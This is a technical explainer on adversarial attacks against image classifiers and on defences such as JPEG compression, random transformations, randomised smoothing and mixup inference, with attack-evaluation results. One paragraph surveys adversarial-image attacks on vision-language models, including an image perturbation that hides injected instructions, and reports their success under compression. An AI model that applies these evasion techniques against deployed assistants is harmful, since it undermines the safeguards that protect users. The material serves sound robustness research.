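The attacker runs the real transformation forwards, calculates the classifier's gradient for the transformed image and applies it to the original image as if the transformation had done nothing. Suppose a coefficient of 14 decodes to 10, the classifier's gradient points towards a higher value, and each step raises the coefficient by 0.8. After one step the coefficient is 14.8 and still decodes to 10, but after two it is 15.6 and decodes to 20. The true gradient is zero at 14, so an attacker who used it would not change the coefficient.

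BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are only approximate. It uses the real transformation in the forward pass and the approximation only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

BPDA also helps explain why JPEG and bit-depth reduction did badly in Guo's harder test. The attacker in that test followed the classifier's gradient at x, whereas BPDA follows it at g(x). If the transformation changes the image little, x and g(x) are very similar, so the attacker came close to using BPDA without knowing about the transformation.

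### JPEG-resistant adversarial examples

Shin and Song built a differentiable version of JPEG. Every step except rounding already has a usable gradient, so they only had to replace the rounding function with

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

This function never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, but its slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero only at whole numbers. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 14 becomes 1.4 after division, where the slope is 0.48, while a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.1, where the slope is only 0.03. The gradient therefore directs the attack towards coefficients near a rounding boundary and away from those that JPEG would probably reset to zero. Shin and Song used their approximation in both the forward and backward passes, then tested the resulting images with real JPEG.

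An attack prepared for one JPEG quality often failed at another. Another attack therefore targeted four versions of the system together, one without JPEG and three with JPEG at qualities 75, 50 and 25. It combined their gradients, giving more weight to the versions it had fooled least. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity limit of 3/255 and ten attack steps.

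| Attack prepared for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| No JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Quality 50 only | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four versions | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

JPEG compression at quality 25 seemed to preserve most of the network's accuracy when the attacker ignored the compression. The combined attack reduced that accuracy to 10.6%, and a defender could not avoid the attack by switching to another tested quality.

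Shin and Song also ran targeted attacks. At a limit of 7/255, the ordinary attack succeeded 99.2% of the time without JPEG but only 0.1% of the time at quality 25. The combined attack raised the success rate at quality 25 to 69.1%. The 691-fold improvement they report is not very informative because the baseline is a single success in 1,000 images. At 9/255, the combined attack succeeded 82.9% of the time at quality 25.

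### When the approximation fails

The identity is a good replacement only if a change to the input moves the output in roughly the same direction. If a defence turned every image into its negative, the identity would point the attacker in exactly the wrong direction. Thermometer encoding is a more realistic example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the output has different dimensions from the input, Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard jump with a gradual ramp rather than using the identity.

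When compression is strong, an attacker who treats JPEG as the identity when computing gradients may change fine patterns that JPEG then erases. A differentiable JPEG gives those changes little weight. If a transformation has no convenient differentiable version, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several approximations against compression defences on ImageNet. Attacks that used the compressor's own gradients or a trained imitation worked best, and those that used the identity were weaker.

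One defence chains several random transformations. Its original evaluation used a BPDA attack that later researchers judged too weak, according to Liu, DiValentin and colleagues (2024) in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) instead uses smooth versions of rounding and similar operations in both the forward and backward passes. A failed BPDA attack is not good evidence that a defence is robust, because the approximation may have caused the failure.

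### The defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues attacked each of Guo's transformations separately. They used BPDA against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, replacing each transformation with the identity on the backward pass. They averaged gradients over random crops to attack cropping, and combined this kind of averaging with BPDA to attack total-variance minimisation and quilting.

Guo and colleagues reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest defences at a distortion of 0.01, the smallest they considered. The new attack lowered accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time. The paper describing the attack gives its limit as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the table. The smaller figure must be right, because it matches a distortion of 0.01 for an image with typical pixel values of about 0.5. That limit is little more than one brightness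 step per value.

Athalye and colleagues did not report a separate attack on the combination of cropping, total-variance minimisation and quilting. They relied instead on the earlier finding that combined defences are seldom much stronger than their strongest part. They also note that quilting may work better if the attacker does not know exactly how the defence performs it.

Guo's paper was one of nine that Athalye and colleagues examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the accepted papers with unproven claims of robustness to white-box attacks. The table gives the accuracy they measured. Limits are L-infinity unless marked RMS (root-mean-square change), and a dash means that Athalye's paper does not give the developers' figure.

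| Defence | How it works | Dataset and limit | Developers' figure | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, RMS 0.005 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects unusual distances to neighbouring examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | — | 5% |
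| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | — | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST, RMS 0.005 | — | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
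| Cascade adversarial training | trains on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not disprove the claims for the two forms of adversarial training, neither of which showed signs of masking. The local intrinsic dimensionality method was not intended as a defence, and it failed even against high-confidence examples made by an attacker unaware of it.

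Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for Defense-GAN among the images that its generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, but the real version does not find the closest generated image exactly, so it altered some of them and the attack failed. A BPDA attack then succeeded only 45% of the time, which means robust accuracy is at most 55%. That figure may come more from the defence's imprecision than from the idea behind it.

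Adding adversarial training did not fix the broken defences. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The combined network had been trained against a weak attack and was not robust to a stronger one. The original evaluation already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used the same examples, so the true robust accuracy could not have been 80%.

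### Later compression defences

SHIELD, a defence from 2018, compresses each part of an image at a randomly chosen JPEG quality and then takes a majority vote among four networks trained on compressed images. Its developers reported that attacks lowered its accuracy by 16.3%, compared with 57.19% for an undefended network. The attacker in these tests knew the networks' architecture but neither their weights nor the defence.

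Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), some of whom had helped develop SHIELD, repeated the test in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* with an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence. Their attack used a differentiable version of JPEG, averaged over the four quality levels, and replaced the majority vote with the average of the networks' logits. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 adversarial examples correctly. The attack also produced the label originally rated least likely in 64.3% of cases. Training the four networks from scratch, instead of deriving them all from one network, reduced this to 48.9%.

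Räber and colleagues confirmed in tests that ordinary JPEG adds little protection. With JPEG compression applied to its inputs, a ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 5.19% against perturbations of 4/255, 0.24% at 8/255 and 0.01% at 16/255. The figures for a vision transformer were even lower.

Neural compressors defended better when their output looked realistic. One of them, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. With perturbations of 8/255, a ResNet-50 classifying its output had an accuracy of 8.60% at low realism and 21.18% at high realism. Räber and colleagues suggest that the realistic details added by the compressor, such as leaf texture, obscure the adversarial noise and keep the image close to those the classifier was trained on. They argue that gradient masking does not explain the result. However, they normally used ten PGD steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and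 10,000, so a longer attack might lower these accuracies.

Compressing an image before an attack can make the attack more effective. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports attacks on images already compressed with JPEG. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a one-step attack with changes of 0.03 reduced a network's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and to 8.5% on compressed ones. A compression defence compresses the image after the attack, so this result does not measure its robustness.

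### Compression in front of vision-language models

Recent tests have applied JPEG compression to images before passing them to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The attacker usually creates the adversarial image using other models and does not design it to survive compression. Compression often weakens such attacks, but many still succeed.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 75 substantially weakened older attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, while a newer attack remained strong. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported average success rates under JPEG of 58.18% for that newer attack and 70.08% for its own. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment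 for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the three attacks compared succeeded between 55.7% and 80.3% of the time at quality 75. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) found that JPEG consistently weakened an attack that hides instructions in an image, but did not eliminate it.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports the highest success rates, in a small test on 50 images. Its attack fooled GPT-5 between 90% and 96% of the time at JPEG qualities from 70 to 90. Averaging neighbouring pixels lowered the success rate to 56%. These studies use different models and definitions of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But JPEG at moderate quality fails against many attacks that were not designed to survive it, and an adaptive attacker should do at least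 as well.

Stronger compression can look much more effective before the attacker accounts for it. *DRIFT* (2026) tests an adversarial patch against models that control robots. JPEG at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 28.7% when the PGD attack included JPEG. This was still much lower than without compression, so JPEG gave some protection against that attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) finds that JPEG's robust accuracy also depends on the range of qualities the attacker prepared for.

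## Random transformations

An attacker can build a fixed transformation such as JPEG compression into the attack. If the defence instead draws a new transformation at random for each image, the attacker may know every possible transformation but not which one the defence will use. Guo and colleagues thought this uncertainty was crucial to a strong defence. Randomness also masks the gradient, because the gradient changes with each draw.

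### Averaging over the draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with both problems. The attacker stops trying to predict the draw and looks for an image that fools the classifier on average. Let t be a transformation that the defence chooses with probability p(t), and f(t(x)) the classifier's output for the transformed image. The average output is

E[ f(t(x)) ] = Σ p(t) · f(t(x)), summed over all t

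The probabilities do not depend on x, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = Σ p(t) · ∇ₓ f(t(x)) = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

The gradient of the average output is therefore the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate it by drawing n transformations, calculating the gradient for each and taking the mean:

(1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)), summed over i = 1, …, n

The same derivation works for the loss.

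If the gradient for one pixel value has a standard deviation of s from draw to draw, the mean of n draws has a typical error of s/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. PGD with an L-infinity limit uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If a pixel's gradient is normally distributed with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, one draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, the mean of 40 draws 74%, of 100 draws 84% and of 400 draws 98%. Each draw needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so an attack with 1,000 steps and 40 draws per step calculates 40,000 gradients for a single image.

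### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the simplest random defences. It enlarges a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position on a black 331×331 background, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining. With the defence, four ImageNet networks still correctly classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of the images they had classified correctly without it.

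The table gives the defended accuracy of one of these networks, Inception-v3. The fast-gradient attack changes each value by up to 10 brightness steps.

| What the attacker prepared for | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the defence | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed patterns together | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

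DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both stop just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the image can restore the correct label. The high figures in those columns are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. They also tested only four patterns, with the image in one of the four corners of a background one pixel larger. On Carlini–Wagner examples made for three of the corners, the network was 70.2% accurate when the image was in the fourth. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial examples rarely transfer between patterns.

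Athalye and colleagues concluded instead that the attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. Their EOT attack avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step. It doesn't need to cover every pattern, because the error of its gradient estimate depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker averages, not on how many patterns exist. With this attack, they reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an example as successful only if the network misclassified it in all ten draws.

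Before that attack, the defence was combined with an adversarially trained network and came second of 107 entries in a public contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The combination scored 0.924 against 156 attacks. The network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A natural response was to add more randomness. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined many individually weak transformations into a defence called BaRT. It applies a random selection of them in random order, each with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising.

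Raff and colleagues tested BaRT on ImageNet with a PGD attack that used both EOT and BPDA, and reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work. As they added transformations, successive steps of the attack became less similar in direction. They concluded that no single perturbation could defeat so many combinations, but a noisy or inaccurate gradient would produce the same pattern.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They had to reimplement BaRT because its developers could not release the code or the trained networks. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and 40 attack steps. The table shows the remaining accuracy for each way the attacker calculated the gradient of the transformations.

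| Gradient of the transformations | All 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly from networks trained to imitate them (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The original evaluation of BaRT used networks trained to imitate the transformations, and here they did worse than treating every transformation as if it changed nothing. Räber and colleagues found the reverse for compression defences, so neither approximation is always the safer choice. Each of BaRT's imitation networks could compute an output pixel only from input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, whereas cropping and enlarging a 224×224 image can move its contents much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered images but applied during an attack to images that earlier transformations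 had already changed, and one bad approximation in a long chain can spoil the whole gradient.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random defence they could. They used only differentiable transformations, so that the approximation could not cause an attack to fail, and searched automatically for the best settings. The defended network was 89.0% accurate on ordinary images and 70.8% accurate under PGD with ordinary EOT, but only 6.3% accurate under a better attack.

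Like ordinary EOT, the new attack had exact gradients, but its estimates varied less between draws. Ordinary EOT calculates a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the logits first, then maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts around groups of layers. It uses momentum too, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Because those earlier steps used other draws, momentum also averages over the randomness. Accuracy fell to 23% with momentum as the only improvement, and to 51% with only the other two.

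AutoAttack left this defence at 85.5% even with EOT. Most of its four attacks stop as soon as an image is misclassified, but the misclassification may be due to a single random draw. In that case, the example often fails to fool the model on the next draw.

Some random combinations are weak even against an oblivious attack. Liu and colleagues used combinations of transformations as detectors, as in feature squeezing, and tested them on PGD examples made for an undefended ImageNet network. About 9% of the combinations detected none of the examples and 32% detected fewer than half, including some combinations of five or more transformations.

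### ME-Net

ME-Net, a defence from 2019, randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels, then treats the image as a matrix and estimates the missing entries from the rest using matrix-completion methods. Its developers train the classifier on many such reconstructions of each image so that it depends less on small details.

The ME-Net paper tested the defence extensively, including with BPDA, but its attack did not average over the random deletions at each step. It restarted the attack several times instead, which does not help much if every attempt follows unreliable gradients.

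Tramèr and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 models at a limit of 8/255, using 200 PGD steps.

| Attack | Standard ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA alone | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA and EOT, 40 draws per step | 15% | 32% |

The same network architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the developers had trained the combined model against the weaker attack in the first row.

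The 15% accuracy that remained for the standard model seems to have little to do with randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the classifier directly, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary undefended network would have fallen close to zero. Training on damaged images had apparently made the classifier slightly more robust, and that benefit doesn't require deleting pixels at random when the classifier is in use.

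They also found that the reconstruction method in these models barely restored the deleted pixels. A different, much slower method did no better, with 13% accuracy under the same attack.

### Attacks that do not average

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that an attacker often does not need EOT to defeat a random defence, although the results above suggest otherwise. They repeated earlier EOT attacks with one draw per step, adjusting only the number and size of the steps. The table covers four of the defences. The original attacks succeeded every time.

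| Defence | Gradients per image with EOT | Gradients per image without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo) | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

PGD draws a new transformation at every step anyway, so a long attack averages over the randomness without calculating a mean. In the example above, one draw gave the correct sign 54% of the time. Over 400 small steps, the pixel would move the right way about 216 times and the wrong way about 184, for a net gain of 32 steps. This also helps explain why Xie's own attacks, which prepared for 21 fixed patterns, failed against the defence, while drawing a fresh pattern at each step defeated it.

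The attack on ME-Net used 40 draws per step, which raised the number of gradient computations from 200 to 8,000. A BPDA attack with 8,000 small steps might have done just as well, but neither paper reports that test.

Averaging gradients over several random draws helped when the defence used more randomness. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers that add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 1,000 gradients per image, a targeted attack succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each and 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each. With half as much noise, one draw per step worked well if the attack ran for long enough.

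### Robustness and invariance

A developer could respond by making the defence more random, but the classifier then has to classify inputs correctly despite the added randomness. If it gives the same answer for every random draw, it is invariant to the transformation, and its output and its vulnerability to attack are the same as without the defence. Gao and colleagues argue that random defences protect a classifier only to the extent that it isn't invariant.

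They illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number. The input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around +1 for class +1 and around −1 for class −1. The classifier chooses the class by the sign of the input. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move the input by up to ε. The table gives the results of their formulas for σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The last column is the product of the other two.

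| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these still correct under attack | Correct under attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random shift at first seems to help. This is because the column leaves out ordinary inputs that the shift causes the model to misclassify. Those inputs are near the boundary, where the attacker could easily have changed the model's answer. Retraining and voting restore accuracy on ordinary inputs and remove the apparent gain. The last column uses the usual definition of robust accuracy, and by that measure the defence never helps in this example.

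Their theorem proves the trade-off only for this simple setting, so the evidence that it applies to image classifiers comes from experiments. On Imagenette, they protected a network with up to six of BaRT's transformations. Further training on transformed images raised the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The effect was similar but weaker with random noise. At noise levels of 0.3 or more, a targeted attack was almost impossible before the extra training and succeeded much more often afterwards.

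Sitawarin and colleagues obtained a less clear-cut result on CIFAR-10. Their tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy at 8/255 under the new attack, even though its network had been trained on the transformations, while an ordinary network kept 0%. Some protection can therefore survive such training, at least against the best attack they had. However, the defence's accuracy on ordinary images was 81.1%, compared with 95.1% for the ordinary network. This is consistent with the network not being fully invariant. Mądry's adversarial training had similar accuracy on ordinary images, at 81.9%, but kept 45.3% under attack.

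### Does a higher cost to the attacker count?

Randomness can make an attack require much more computation. Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps against their tuned defence on Imagenette before accuracy stopped falling, and each step used several random draws. On an ordinary network, PGD comes close to its best result in about ten steps.

Athalye and colleagues don't consider a defence more robust just because attacking it takes longer. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, and succeeds equally often, they consider the defences equally robust. This is reasonable when the attacker has white-box access, because he can run the attack on his own computers for as long as he likes.

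The number of queries matters more if the attacker has no copy of the model and can only submit images and observe the answers. Each query then takes time or money, and the service's owner may notice thousands of similar images. Gao and colleagues accept that random defences help here if the attacker can make only a few queries and knows little about the transformations. They warn that an attacker may be able to work out the transformations from the answers and then average over them using the attacker's own model.

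Randomness can also help an attacker who has several attempts. Suppose an adversarial example fools the classifier under 30% of the random transformations the defence might draw. If the attacker submits it ten times and the defence makes a new draw each time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender can prevent this by averaging over many draws for each answer, but the system then behaves almost like a fixed classifier.

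Randomness also increases the defender's computation, because each step of adversarial training then needs a longer attack. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random defence with 50 steps of the new attack, five times the usual number; 1,000 steps would have taken too much computation. Accuracy under attack rose from 6.3% to only 8.7% on Imagenette, and from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, where it was still lower than with adversarial training without random transformations.

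### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random noise in a way that allows a proof. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each copy, and lets the classifier vote on the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the method and its guarantee in a 2019 paper. If the most common class wins a share p₁ of all possible noisy copies and no other class wins more than p₂, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 distortion below

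R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. For a closer vote of 60% to 40%, the radius is only about 0.13.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier with these vote shares. With two classes, its decision boundary is a flat plane. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the image must lie 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the plane. An attacker who moves the image by less than that leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the original side. Any other classifier with the same vote shares is at least as hard to attack.

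The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and this proof, and has unlimited computing power. The attacker cannot choose the noise, and averaging over it wouldn't help because the guarantee already concerns the average. The other random defences had no bound on how far a perturbation could move the average.

In practice, the defender cannot calculate p₁ exactly, so they estimate a cautious lower bound from a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee therefore holds only with high confidence. The sample size also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 copies receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is still only 1.9, and the defender needs 100 times as much computation.

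More noise increases the radius for the same vote shares, but it also hides more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes and its votes become closer. The certificate only guarantees that the label will stay the same, and a wrong label can have a large radius too. A tester who wants a lower bound on robust accuracy must therefore count only the images with both the correct label and a large enough radius. This bound is usually far below the accuracy measured under attack. For example, the 33% proven for the certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison is less than half the best RobustBench score at the same limit.

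The radius also covers only small L2 changes. Rotating a photograph slightly or covering part of it with a patch can produce an L2 distortion far larger than 0.64. Small L-infinity changes also add up across an image. An L2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to about 3/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 0.5/255 to every value in a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. The attacks that Gao and colleagues ran on noisy ImageNet classifiers could change every value by 8/255, an L2 distortion of up to 12, so their success does not contradict the proof.

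## Mixup inference and its authors' evidence for it

Mixup inference is a random defence that blends the input image with unrelated pictures, often in equal parts. This changes the image much more than most random transformations, which alter it only slightly. *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2020) proposed the defence for networks trained with mixup, because these networks have already learned to classify blended images.

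### Training on blended images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the training method. It replaces each training image and its label with a weighted average of two:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two random training images. Their labels yᵢ and yⱼ are lists with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If xᵢ shows a truck, xⱼ shows a cat and λ is 0.7, every pixel of the blend is 70% from the truck image and 30% from the cat image. The network learns to output "70% truck, 30% cat".

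Mixup training draws a new λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution at each step. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10, which makes all values of λ equally likely. As α approaches 0, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ordinary training.

Mixup training is meant to make a network's predictions change linearly between training images. Zhang and colleagues tested this on blends of two CIFAR-10 images and found that a network trained with mixup predicted a class belonging to neither image less often than one trained without it. Mixup also reduced one network's error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 3.8% to 2.7%, with almost no extra computation. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 of the similar methods that mixup has inspired.

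Mixup alone gives little protection against adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. A one-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 9.3% and a mixup-trained network's to 24.8%, but a ten-step attack reduced them to 0.1% and 0.4%.

In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. Their mixup-trained network was 67.4% accurate after one attack step, 7.3% after seven and 0.7% after twenty.

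The likely reason is that mixup controls the network's predictions only along the straight lines between training images. An attacker can choose any direction, and in some directions a tiny perturbation still changes the predicted class.

### Adding adversarial training

Lamb and colleagues therefore combined mixup with adversarial training. In each training step, they calculate the mixup loss on a batch of ordinary images. They then attack the same images with seven steps of PGD, blend the resulting adversarial examples with one another, and calculate the mixup loss on those blends. The network learns from the average of the two losses.

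Adding blending to adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images without changing robustness much. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on ordinary images fell from 12.32% to 6.45%, while the error rate under 20 steps of PGD went from 54.87% to 54.89%. Lamb and colleagues suggest that blending helps because it creates new training images, and adversarial training seems to need more of them than ordinary training does.

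Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found no sign of it. On a smaller network at a limit of 5/255, increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps raised the error rate only from 45.03% to 45.56%. Examples transferred from two other robust networks were less effective than a direct attack, with error rates of 25.02% and 28.85%. When they raised the limit to 50/255, PGD succeeded every time, so the gradients it followed were still useful. These checks matter for mixup inference because Pang and colleagues got their best results with a network of this kind, and part of the robustness they report comes from its training.

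### How mixup inference works

Pang and colleagues argue that directly classifying an image makes poor use of a mixup-trained network, because an adversarial perturbation works near one particular image while the network's linear behaviour extends over long distances. Their defence moves the input a long way before classifying it:

1. The network classifies the input x and gives a predicted label.
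2. The defence draws a clean image s at random from a stored collection.
3. The network classifies the blend λx + (1 − λ)s.
4. The defence repeats steps 2 and 3 with new images and averages the predictions.

The defence outputs the class with the highest average. Pang and colleagues describe two variants, which differ only in how s is chosen. The predicted-label variant uses images whose label matches the network's prediction for x, while the other-label variant uses images with any other label. According to Tramèr and colleagues, who later tested the defence, it averages over 5 blends in the first variant and 15 in the second.

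Suppose the network correctly labels an ordinary picture of a truck, and λ is 0.5. The other-label variant blends the picture with images from other classes, such as cats, cars and ships. If the network is perfectly linear, it gives each blend 50% truck and 50% one other class, which is a tie. Because the other class changes from blend to blend, averaging the predictions leaves truck at 50% and each of the nine other classes at only about 5.6%, so the final label is still truck.

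Averaging even allows λ to be below one half. With λ = 0.4, the random image has more weight than the input in every blend, so each prediction favours the random image's class. But on average, truck still gets 40% and each other class about 6.7%.

### Shrinkage and transfer

Pang and colleagues divide the network's prediction into two parts. Let x₀ be the original image and δ the attacker's perturbation, so that x = x₀ + δ. Then

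F(x) = H(x₀) + G(δ; x₀)

H is the prediction for the clean image. They assume that mixup training has made it exactly linear for blends of clean images. G is the change that the perturbation causes, and it is zero for an ordinary input. For a blend, this gives

F(λx + (1 − λ)s) = λH(x₀) + (1 − λ)H(s) + G(λδ; λx₀ + (1 − λ)s)

The perturbation inside G is λδ instead of δ, which Pang and colleagues call perturbation shrinkage. It also acts on a blended image instead of the one it was made for, which they call input transfer. In their conference slides, they write that the two effects give a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

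They count robustness as improved if, for an adversarial example, the defence raises the score of the true class y and lowers the score of the wrong class ŷ that the network predicted. To express this as a condition on the perturbation, let ΔGₖ be its effect on class k before blending minus its average effect after blending. An attack usually makes G negative for the true class and positive for the wrong one. With L classes and confident predictions for the clean images, the conditions are:

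| Variant | Wrong class ŷ | True class y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | ΔG > 1 − λ | ΔG < −(1 − λ) |
| Other label | ΔG > 0 | ΔG < −(1 − λ)(L − 2)/(L − 1) |

The other-label conditions are easier to meet. Blending with images of the predicted class raises that class's score, so the perturbation has to lose more of its effect before the score falls. Blending with images of other classes adds nothing to the score of the wrongly predicted class and adds a little to the score of the true one.

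To see what the two variants can do, suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a truck so that the network is certain it is a cat. There are ten classes and λ is 0.5. The table compares two possible effects of the perturbation after blending.

| Method | Effect of the perturbation after blending | Truck | Cat | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | — | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Predicted label | halved | 0% | 100% | 0% |
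| Predicted label | gone | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Other label | halved | 5.6% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Other label | gone | 55.6% | 0% | 5.6% |

The predicted-label variant cannot recover the truck here. Even if blending removes the perturbation's effect entirely, the added cat images leave the two classes tied. However, the cat score falls from 100% to 50%. For an ordinary picture of a cat it would stay at 100%, because a blend of two cats is still a cat. A large fall in the predicted class's score is therefore a sign of tampering, so this variant can serve as a detector.

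The combined version first runs the predicted-label variant as a detector. If the detector flags the input, the combined version classifies it with the other-label variant. Otherwise it keeps the network's original prediction. Pang's code uses a λ of 0.5 for detection and 0.4 for classification, with a detection threshold of 0.2.

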